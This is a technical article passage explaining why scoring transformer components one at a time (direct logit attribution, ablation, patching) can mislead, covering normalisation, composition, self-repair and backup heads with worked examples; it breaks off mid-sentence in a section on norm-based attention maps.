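# The limits of component-by-component analysis of transformers, and the "Lens" methods

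## The parts of a transformer and the practice of scoring them one at a time

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Transformers are therefore the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that transformers suit this work because they are modular and because their parts add their outputs to a shared running total. Since a sum is easy to split into its terms, researchers often score each part separately, for instance by how much it raised the model's score for a particular next word.

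GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, so there are 192 parts to score. But each part computes its output from what the earlier parts have added, so separate scores can be misleading about what the model does as a whole.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A leading space can change how a word is cut. In one tokeniser, " Ralph" with the space is a single token, while "Ralph" becomes "R" and "alph". For each token, the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers called the token's embedding. $d$ is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

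From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the residual vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $h_t^0$ is the embedding, and $L$ is the number of layers. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities for the next token.

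### Attention heads and MLPs

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Take $x_t$ to be a head's input at position $t$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. It then compares the query at the current position with the key at each position $s$ up to and including that one:

$$A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad a_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

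Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64. The weights $A_{t,s}$ sum to one over $s$ and form the attention pattern, usually abbreviated softmax($QK^\top$). They determine how much the head takes from each position $s$, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from there into the residual stream at position $t$. The attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

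Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this split in one-layer models with attention but no MLPs. A head's attention pattern depends on both the current word and the earlier word, but the information it moves depends only on the earlier word. So if a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often saw errors of this kind in the weights.

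The other main part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network). It works on each position separately and mixes the dimensions of the vector it finds there:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

leaving out bias terms, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $g(W_{\text{in}} x)$ are the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by how active the neuron is. Newer models alter the details: Llama 3 has gated MLPs, for example, and DeepSeek-V3 has "mixture-of-experts" layers. The layer's output still goes into the same running total.

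### Normalisation and the order of operations

Between these steps the model rescales its vectors so that their size stays under control. Two formulas are common, LayerNorm and RMSNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

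The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ are the same operations for every input, so an analyst can fold them into the neighbouring weights. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the division can't be folded in this way, because the model computes a new $\sigma$ for every vector.

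Most current models are "pre-norm": they normalise what goes into each layer and leave the residual stream itself alone. Writing $N$ for either kind of normalisation, one block and the final prediction are

$$\tilde h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}\big(N(h^{\ell-1})\big)_t, \qquad h_t^{\ell} = \tilde h_t^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(\tilde h_t^{\ell})\big), \qquad z_t = W_U\, N(h_t^{L}).$$

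The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, an early Google model, were "post-norm", meaning that they normalised after each addition, so an attention step computed $N(h + \text{Attn}(h))$. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two orders in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* and found pre-norm easier to train. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls it the current standard. The order also matters for interpretation, because in a post-norm model every later normalisation rescales what an early layer added, so the model's state is no longer a plain running total of the layers' outputs. For this reason, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces credit backwards through a model part by part, assumes pre-norm. Models like the original BERT would need a different decomposition.

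*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, more recent arrangement, which normalises a layer's output as well as its input before adding the output to the stream. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 both use it. The stream is still a running total if one counts the rescaled output as what the layer added. Splitting an attention layer into its heads is harder, however, because all the heads in that layer now share a divisor.

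In any pre-norm model, the last normalization divisor, $\sigma$, depends on more components than any earlier one, because the final residual vector contains the output of every earlier head and MLP. If one component's output changes, $\sigma$ changes too and rescales the contributions of all the others, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains.

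### Direct logit attribution

Following the pre-norm equations from the first layer to the last gives the final residual vector as a sum. At the last position of the prompt, dropping the position index,

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} a^{\ell,j} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell} = \sum_c c ,$$

where $a^{\ell,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $m^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $c$ runs over all these terms and the embedding. Now take the logit of one token $w$, whose row in $W_U$ is $u_w$, and put the sum into LayerNorm. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so everything splits except the division by $\sigma$. Direct logit attribution deals with this by treating $\sigma$ as a constant, equal to the value $\sigma^*$ that it had in this particular run:

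$$z_w = u_w\cdot\beta + \sum_c \text{DLA}_w(c), \qquad \text{DLA}_w(c) = \frac{u_w\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(c-\mu(c))\big)}{\sigma^*}.$$

Each component gets a score in logits, and the scores add up to the model's output logit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this decomposition with LayerNorm, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses it with RMSNorm.

The same algebra also works for smaller parts of the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives versions for a single neuron and for the part of a head's output that came from one position. *Sparse Readout Prism* splits each layer's score among directions that a separately trained network has identified as meaningful features, plus a remainder that those directions don't account for.

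Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a single token's score has no absolute meaning. The usual remedy is to score the difference between two candidate tokens, replacing $u_w$ with $u_w - u_v$. For a single token, *Every Component Is a Lookup* subtracts the average row of $W_U$ instead. Contributions to a logit also do not convert into contributions to a probability, because softmax is strongly non-linear. *IG-Lens* (2026) raises this objection and sets out to divide up the probability itself.

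The direct effect of a component $c$ is the original logit minus the logit after removing $c$ from the final sum and normalising again. It can differ greatly from direct logit attribution, even in a toy case. Suppose we use RMSNorm with $d=2$ and all learned scales equal to one, two components add $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the token's row in $W_U$ is $(1,0)$. The divisor $r$ is about 3.54, so the logit is $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$. Direct logit attribution gives all 0.85 to the first component and nothing to the second. But without the second component, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41, so the second component's direct effect is about $-0.57$.

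Baroni and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They computed both numbers for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$. The error in that copy was zero, as expected from the algebra.

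That is a large error for such a common method, but it was measured in one small model and only for attention heads. The error is also in the size of the scores, so if they were all off by a similar factor, the ranking of the heads could still be about right.

### Attention maps, ablations and vocabulary projections

Direct logit attribution is one of several methods that analyze the parts one at a time. The oldest and simplest in use is the attention map, a picture of one head's weights $A_{t,s}$ for a given sentence. It shows which tokens the head attended to but not the size of the vectors it moved, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

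Ablation is more direct. The experimenter runs the model, replaces one component's output with something else, lets the rest of the computation carry on and records how the prediction changes. The choice of replacement matters:

- zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of texts;
- resample ablation puts in the output that the component gave on a different text;
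- noise ablation puts in the output that it gives when the experimenter has added random noise to the input.

Replacing a component's output with zeros or noise can push the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use, so the change in performance may reflect that disruption more than the component's role. *Pretraining Curricula* uses mean ablation on a two-layer model. It replaces the output of each of the four attention and MLP layers in turn with that layer's average output at the same position, then checks accuracy on each task. This keeps the layer's typical output and removes whatever was specific to the input.

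An ablation measures a component's total effect, including everything that changes downstream. A component may matter only because a later one uses its output (composition), and later components may partly compensate for its removal (self-repair). Direct logit attribution captures neither, so the two methods can give quite different scores to the same head even when both are calculated correctly.

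One can also multiply a single component's output by $W_U$ and list the tokens with the highest scores. This is direct logit attribution for the whole vocabulary at once, usually without the normalisation. The list can be informative for a head that copies a name from earlier in the text, but there is no particular reason to expect the output of a component that mainly feeds later layers to resemble any word.

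### What a state contains, who added it and where it came from

Discussions of these methods often conflate three separate questions. An example from *Week 1*, a Northeastern University teaching page on interpretability, helps distinguish them. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model predicts "trumpet". The logit lens, which decodes the residual vector at successive depths, gives "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet".

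At one depth, the state decodes to "jazz". That word is one description of what the state contains, but content that an analyst can decode may play no part in the model's later computation. Researchers at Northeastern University raise the same doubt about a well-known finding that models translating from French to Chinese pass through English words in their middle layers.

Direct logit attribution or ablation is needed to find which component put "jazz" there. Decoding can't identify it, because decoding gives the level a prediction has reached at some depth, while a layer's contribution is the change it made to that level. *IG-Lens* notes that the sum of the decoded probabilities across layers has no meaning.

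"Miles" and "Davis" are the obvious candidates for the input tokens it came from, but showing this takes a method that traces information back to the prompt. Splitting a head's logit contribution by source position is a partial solution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this and adds up the contributions over spans of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text influenced the next token. However, a position's contribution may not come only from the token there. By the middle layers, the vector at "Davis" may already hold a good deal of information that attention brought over from "Miles".

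A vocabulary readout is a ranked list of tokens computed from an intermediate residual vector to describe its content. A token attribution scores how much each input token contributed to an output, to show where the output came from. The two are easy to confuse because both list tokens with numbers, but a readout can include any token in the vocabulary, such as "jazz", which isn't in the prompt, while an attribution scores only the tokens in the prompt.

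"Lens" is a loose name for two kinds of method. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses produce vocabulary readouts, while TensorLens produces token attributions.

### Jacobians and frozen maps

Several of these methods rely on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of an output vector with respect to an input vector. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For example,

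$$f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1x_2,\; 3x_2) \quad\text{has the Jacobian}\quad J = \begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point $(2,5)$ the top left entry is 5, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.05.

A Jacobian is a different thing from the map that one gets by holding a normalisation scale fixed. For RMSNorm with $\gamma$ equal to one and $\epsilon$ left out, the two matrices are

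$$J = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{d\,r^2}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \frac{1}{r}\, I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $F$ by $x$ gives back exactly what the normalisation produced. Multiplying $J$ by $x$ gives zero, because making the whole input vector slightly longer does not change the normalised result at all. The frozen map $F$ therefore suits the job of dividing up an output that has already occurred, and the Jacobian describes how the output would respond to a small change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization* swaps $J$ for $F$ on purpose when it computes gradients, so that the rescaling does not hide part of a component's own contribution.

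## How attention, MLPs and normalisation change one another's effect

A model with one attention head, one MLP and a final normalisation is enough to show how separate scores go wrong. Suppose its residual stream has two coordinates and starts at $(0,1)$. The head adds $(2,0)$. The MLP then computes $-0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, and since $x_1$ is now 2, it adds $(-1,0)$. The stream ends at $(1,1)$. RMSNorm divides this by its root mean square, which is 1, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, also 1. (To keep the arithmetic short, this MLP works on the stream without normalising it first.)

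Direct logit attribution gives the head +2 and the MLP −1, which add up to the logit. Ablation gives different numbers. Here is what happens when we replace one output or both with zeros and run the rest of the model again:

| Parts left in | Final stream | Divisor | Logit | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head and MLP | $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | none |
| MLP only | $(0,1)$ | 0.707 | 0 | −1 |
| head only | $(2,1)$ | 1.581 | 1.265 | +0.265 |
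| neither | $(0,1)$ | 0.707 | 0 | −1 |

Removing the head lowers the logit by only 1, although the head's score was 2, because the MLP then has nothing to subtract. Removing the MLP raises the logit by only 0.265, although the MLP's score was −1, because the vector is then longer and normalisation divides it by a larger number. These two changes add up to −0.735, but removing both parts changes the logit by −1, the same as removing the head alone.

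Holding the divisor at 1 separates the two causes. Removing the MLP then raises the logit by exactly 1, as its score implied, so the MLP's mismatch comes from the normalisation. Removing the head still lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2, because the MLP depends on the head.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses the same pair, a head and the MLP of its own block, but with a normalisation layer between them, as in a real transformer. It treats the interaction as the error in assuming that ablating a set of parts only deletes their terms from a sum. Because of the normalisation layer, removing the head also rescales everything else that reaches the MLP, so the MLP's output can change even if the MLP made no use of what the head added.

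### Composition and induction heads

Attention heads also depend on earlier heads, and Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependence. An earlier head's output can change a later head's queries (query composition), keys (key composition) or values (value composition). Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what information it moves.

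In value composition, where a later head $h_2$ reads the output of an earlier head $h_1$ through its values, the two behave like one extra head with the attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Query and key composition can't be simplified this way, because the earlier head's output goes through the later head's softmax.

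Their main example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", the name has occurred once, and the model has just reached "Durs" again. Predicting "ley" takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the earlier "ley", a head in the first layer attends to the token before it and copies information about "Durs" into the stream there.
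2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key for that position from the stream, so the key now carries information about "Durs".
3. The query at the current "Durs" matches this key, and the induction head attends to the earlier "ley".
4. The induction head copies "ley" forward and raises its logit.

This also works on random tokens repeated in the same order, so it doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

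Neither head explains the behaviour alone. The previous-token head does the same thing whether or not the name comes up again, and without it the induction head has no key to match. But direct logit attribution attributes the effect to the induction head. The previous-token head's essential output lies at an earlier position, so it isn't a term in the sum for the current position's logits. Ablating each head in turn would show that both matter, but not that one works through the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can also miss the connection. When the induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated, and a small change in the key has almost no effect.

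To find such pairs, the researchers compared the weights of the two heads. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, their measure of key composition is

$$\frac{\big\|W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\big\|_F}{\big\|W_{QK}^{h_2}\big\|_F\,\big\|W_{OV}^{h_1}\big\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they at first reported significant composition only between the induction heads and a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected figure showed more: two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Since the measure uses only the weights, a high value means that two heads can interact, and it takes a run on actual text to see whether they do.

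They tested value composition separately by freezing all the attention patterns and deleting the virtual heads, which are the paths that run through two heads in a row. This had little effect on the loss in their small model, though they suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger ones.

### Erasure

What a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) suggests that cancelling might be useful because the stream has limited space. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The paper also reports hints of such "memory management" in the weights. Some MLP neurons add almost the exact opposite of the direction they respond to, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and add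 a negative copy of what is there.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau et al., 2023) shows that in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model, later heads consistently remove the output of an earlier head. Direct logit attribution can then credit the earlier head with content that never reaches the model's output, and give the heads that erase it scores of the opposite sign.

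*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) counts this as erasure only if the later component cancels the earlier output because that output is there. Direct logit attribution can't test for this causal link, since two models can have identical scores but respond differently to the same ablation. Suppose the MLP in the worked example added $(-1,0)$ whatever the stream contained. The scores would still be +2 and −1, but removing the head would now leave the stream at $(-1,1)$ and the logit at −1, a fall of 2 instead of 1.

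### Self-repair

If later components compensate for an ablation, the ablated component looks less important than its direct effect would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated whole layers on Counterfact, a dataset of factual prompts, and found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and the change in the logit from ablating it.

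Rushing and Nanda tested whether the same thing happens with single heads and ordinary text. They applied resample ablation to one head at a time and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct logit attribution. For the head in the worked example this is $-1-(-2) = 1$, so the MLP makes up for half of the loss.

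They ran the test on every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, over a million tokens of its training data. They also tested other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Since a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in each kind of model, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

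Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair too. That model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after them. For such a head, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. The same formula gives the result of removing the MLP in the worked example. There $S=1$, $S'=1.581$, the logit is 1 and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is +1, so the change is $-0.3675 + 0.6325 = 0.265$.

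In the real models, the divisor usually shrank instead. The output of a head that strongly supports the right token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector and shrinks the divisor, which enlarges the remaining logits. For head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. This is one reason Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation.

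One paper on self-repair estimates that the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The paper limits the value for each token to between 0 and 100%, and warns that the figure is only a rough indication. Elsewhere it gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The estimate is good evidence that the normalisation matters, but it doesn't establish exactly how much.

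Some of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that, like the MLP in the worked example, cancel part of the head's output in the ordinary run and cancel less of it when the head is removed. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in Llama-7B's final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 8 in layer 30. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

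It isn't clear why self-repair happens. The part due to normalisation looks like a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates. Rushing and Nanda also discuss the "iterative inference" hypothesis that many layers each reduce whatever error is left in the current prediction. If one head doesn't perform a task, a later head that can perform it would then do so instead. They found some heads whose behaviour fits this hypothesis, but their impression was that previous-token and induction heads show no self-repair.

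### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers have studied self-repair most closely on indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Three of them, the "name movers", help put the right name into the output. Another eight are backups, which become important only when the name movers are removed.

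*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Without the three name movers, the gap is still 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

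*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a signature of redundancy. That reading is reasonable here, but a mismatch doesn't prove redundancy. In the worked example, removing both parts also has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals (1 against 0.735), even though the MLP counteracts the head and couldn't replace it.

Scoring heads one at a time underrates both the name movers and their backups. Removing the name movers seems almost harmless because the backups compensate, and the backups seem unimportant because the name movers are still active. Better scores of the same kind may not help. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects, in which case any score based on these is the same for both heads.

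They measure the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again without them, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Freezing the normalisation divisors raised the 94% to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain the result. The method was much less precise beyond this case. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair the researchers measured directly.

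### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

One option is to remove LayerNorm from the model. Baroni and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small and the larger GPT-2 models. The loss rose only slightly, by about 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest.

Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact for direct effects in these models, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of an ablation without running it. This suggests that LayerNorm wasn't the main source of attribution patching's errors. The softmax in the attention layers and the activation functions in the MLPs are still non-linear.

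A score that measures a component's direct effect exactly can also be a poor guide to its total effect. With the divisor fixed at 1, the head in the worked example directly adds exactly 2 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. Removing LayerNorm doesn't eliminate composition, erasure or backup heads. The fine-tuned models also differ slightly from the originals, so a finding about their mechanisms applies to the originals only if fine-tuning left those mechanisms unchanged.

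### How large the interactions are

Resample ablation with an altered version of the prompt is a form of activation patching, which can go in two directions. "Noising" runs the model on the original prompt and patches in one output from the altered prompt. "Denoising" runs the model on the altered prompt and patches in one output from the original. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different things if the component interacts with the rest of the model. Let $Y(p,q)$ be the result of running the model on prompt $p$ with the component's output from prompt $q$, and let $a$ be the original prompt and $a'$ the altered one. Then

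$$\underbrace{Y(a,a)-Y(a,a')}_{\text{noising}} \;=\; \underbrace{Y(a',a)-Y(a',a')}_{\text{denoising}} \;+\; \text{INT},$$

where INT is the interaction.

In the worked example, suppose the head adds nothing on the altered prompt, so the MLP adds nothing either and the logit is 0. Noising the MLP takes the logit from 1 to 1.265, so its noising score is −0.265. Denoising it adds $(-1,0)$ to a stream of $(0,1)$, which takes the logit from 0 to −1, so its denoising score is −1. The interaction is 0.735, and all of it comes from the normalisation, since nothing else follows the MLP. With a constant divisor, both scores would be −1.

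Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts are nearly the same, or if the later computation is close to linear over the relevant range.

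To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked all the attention heads in several models by their noising and denoising scores and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when the altered prompt contained no repeated name. The correlation could be lower in larger models. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium for indirect object identification with no repeated name in the altered prompt, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about predicting a later year.

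The noising and denoising rankings miss different heads. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a name mover, has the highest denoising score, 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising score is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Most of the heads that detect the repeated name have denoising scores near zero, because their output only matters when other heads are active too.

Large groups of heads also interact. Patching all 144 heads lowered the gap between the right and wrong names by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit. The other 118 heads widen the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and narrow it by about 1.1 when the circuit is patched. A single positive or negative score for those 118 heads would therefore have the wrong sign in one of the two cases.

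Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. In the same measurements, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Some of the other backup heads do have a larger effect when the name movers are removed. For example, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues describe removal as zeroing a head's output, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch in its output from another prompt, which may partly explain why their results differ.

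Some interactions are smaller. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares the joint effect of ablating a head and an MLP to the sum of their separate effects in a pretrained model. For one pair of prompts about Mary and John, the relative difference was 0.124. The result covers only one head and one MLP, chosen because each was the first of its kind in the circuit, so it is weak evidence of what is typical.

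### When separate scores are good enough, and path patching

Scoring components one at a time can still be useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires separating the important components from the unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose a good part of its measured effect to self-repair and still be identified as important. This argument is weakest for heads of borderline importance and for heads with almost complete self-repair, like the three name movers.

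The formula for INT suggests that separate scores should also work when the two prompts are very similar. An analyst can check this by patching in both directions and seeing whether the scores agree. But similar prompts can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, for example, the noising and denoising rankings nearly match, but noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26.

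Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, whose weights come from compiling a short program into a transformer. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on Tracr models and still fail on a trained language model.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* scores the interactions themselves by adding up each component's estimated influence on all later heads or all later MLPs. It then compares these totals with how much worse the model predicts text when that component is knocked out. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on attention. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect real dependencies, but the experiments knocked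 out one component at a time, so they don't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing several together.

Path patching directly tests a particular dependency by changing what one component passes to another while leaving the first component's other connections unchanged. This is possible because each component's input is a sum, so an experimenter can replace a single term. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a one-layer model in which a head affects the logits both directly and through the MLP.

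The worked example has the same two paths. With the divisor held at 1, cutting the head's direct path lowers the logit by 2, and cutting its path through the MLP raises it by 1. The sum, −1, is the full effect of removing the head. One could also cut only the link from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys. If the model then stopped predicting "ley", that would support the explanation in a way that ablating each head separately can't.

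Path patching alone doesn't solve the normalisation problem. If we recompute the divisor in the worked example, the two cuts change the logit by −2 and +0.265, which no longer add up to −1. An analyst has to hold the divisor fixed or treat the normalisation as another component on the path.

There are also many paths to test, since GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, before counting MLPs or paths with more than two components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations, which is infeasible for current large models, is guaranteed to account for every interaction. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two extra runs per candidate, but the analyst must already know which heads to remove first.

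## Attention maps widened to include values, residuals, normalisation and MLPs

An attention map shows one head's weights but leaves out the value vectors that those weights multiply, the residual stream that carries each token's own information forward, the normalisation and the MLP. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers added these parts to the map one at a time. The expanded map is still a grid with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. Most of this work studied BERT, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Its positions can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

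### Attention weights and value vectors

A head's output is a sum of terms $A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$, and the attention weight $A_{t,s}$ is only one factor in each term. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, but the vectors $W_O W_V x_s$ for these tokens have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5, although a raw attention map ranks the first token higher.

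Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each source by the length of the whole term:

$$n_{t,s} = \big\| A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s \big\| .$$

For a layer with several heads, they add up the heads' vectors from the same source before taking the length.

They tried this on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each passage, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. The vector lengths support this explanation. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69 for separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for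 ordinary tokens. The largest separator weights therefore tended to multiply the smallest vectors, so separators add little to the output despite their large attention weights.

BERT's heads also take less from common words, because those words have shorter vectors. Vector length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, with rarer words having longer vectors, while attention weights had almost no correlation with it (0.06).

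The researchers also used the scores from a German-to-English translation model to match German words with English ones. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, then compared the results with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms, averaged over five training runs. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. This evidence is useful because the reference doesn't come from the model, although a correct alignment doesn't prove that the model relied on it to translate.

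### Residual connections and LayerNorm

The 2020 score covers only what attention moves, but the layer then adds this to the vector that was already at the position. The same group included that vector, and the LayerNorm that follows it in BERT, in a second paper: Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They first credit each source $s$ with

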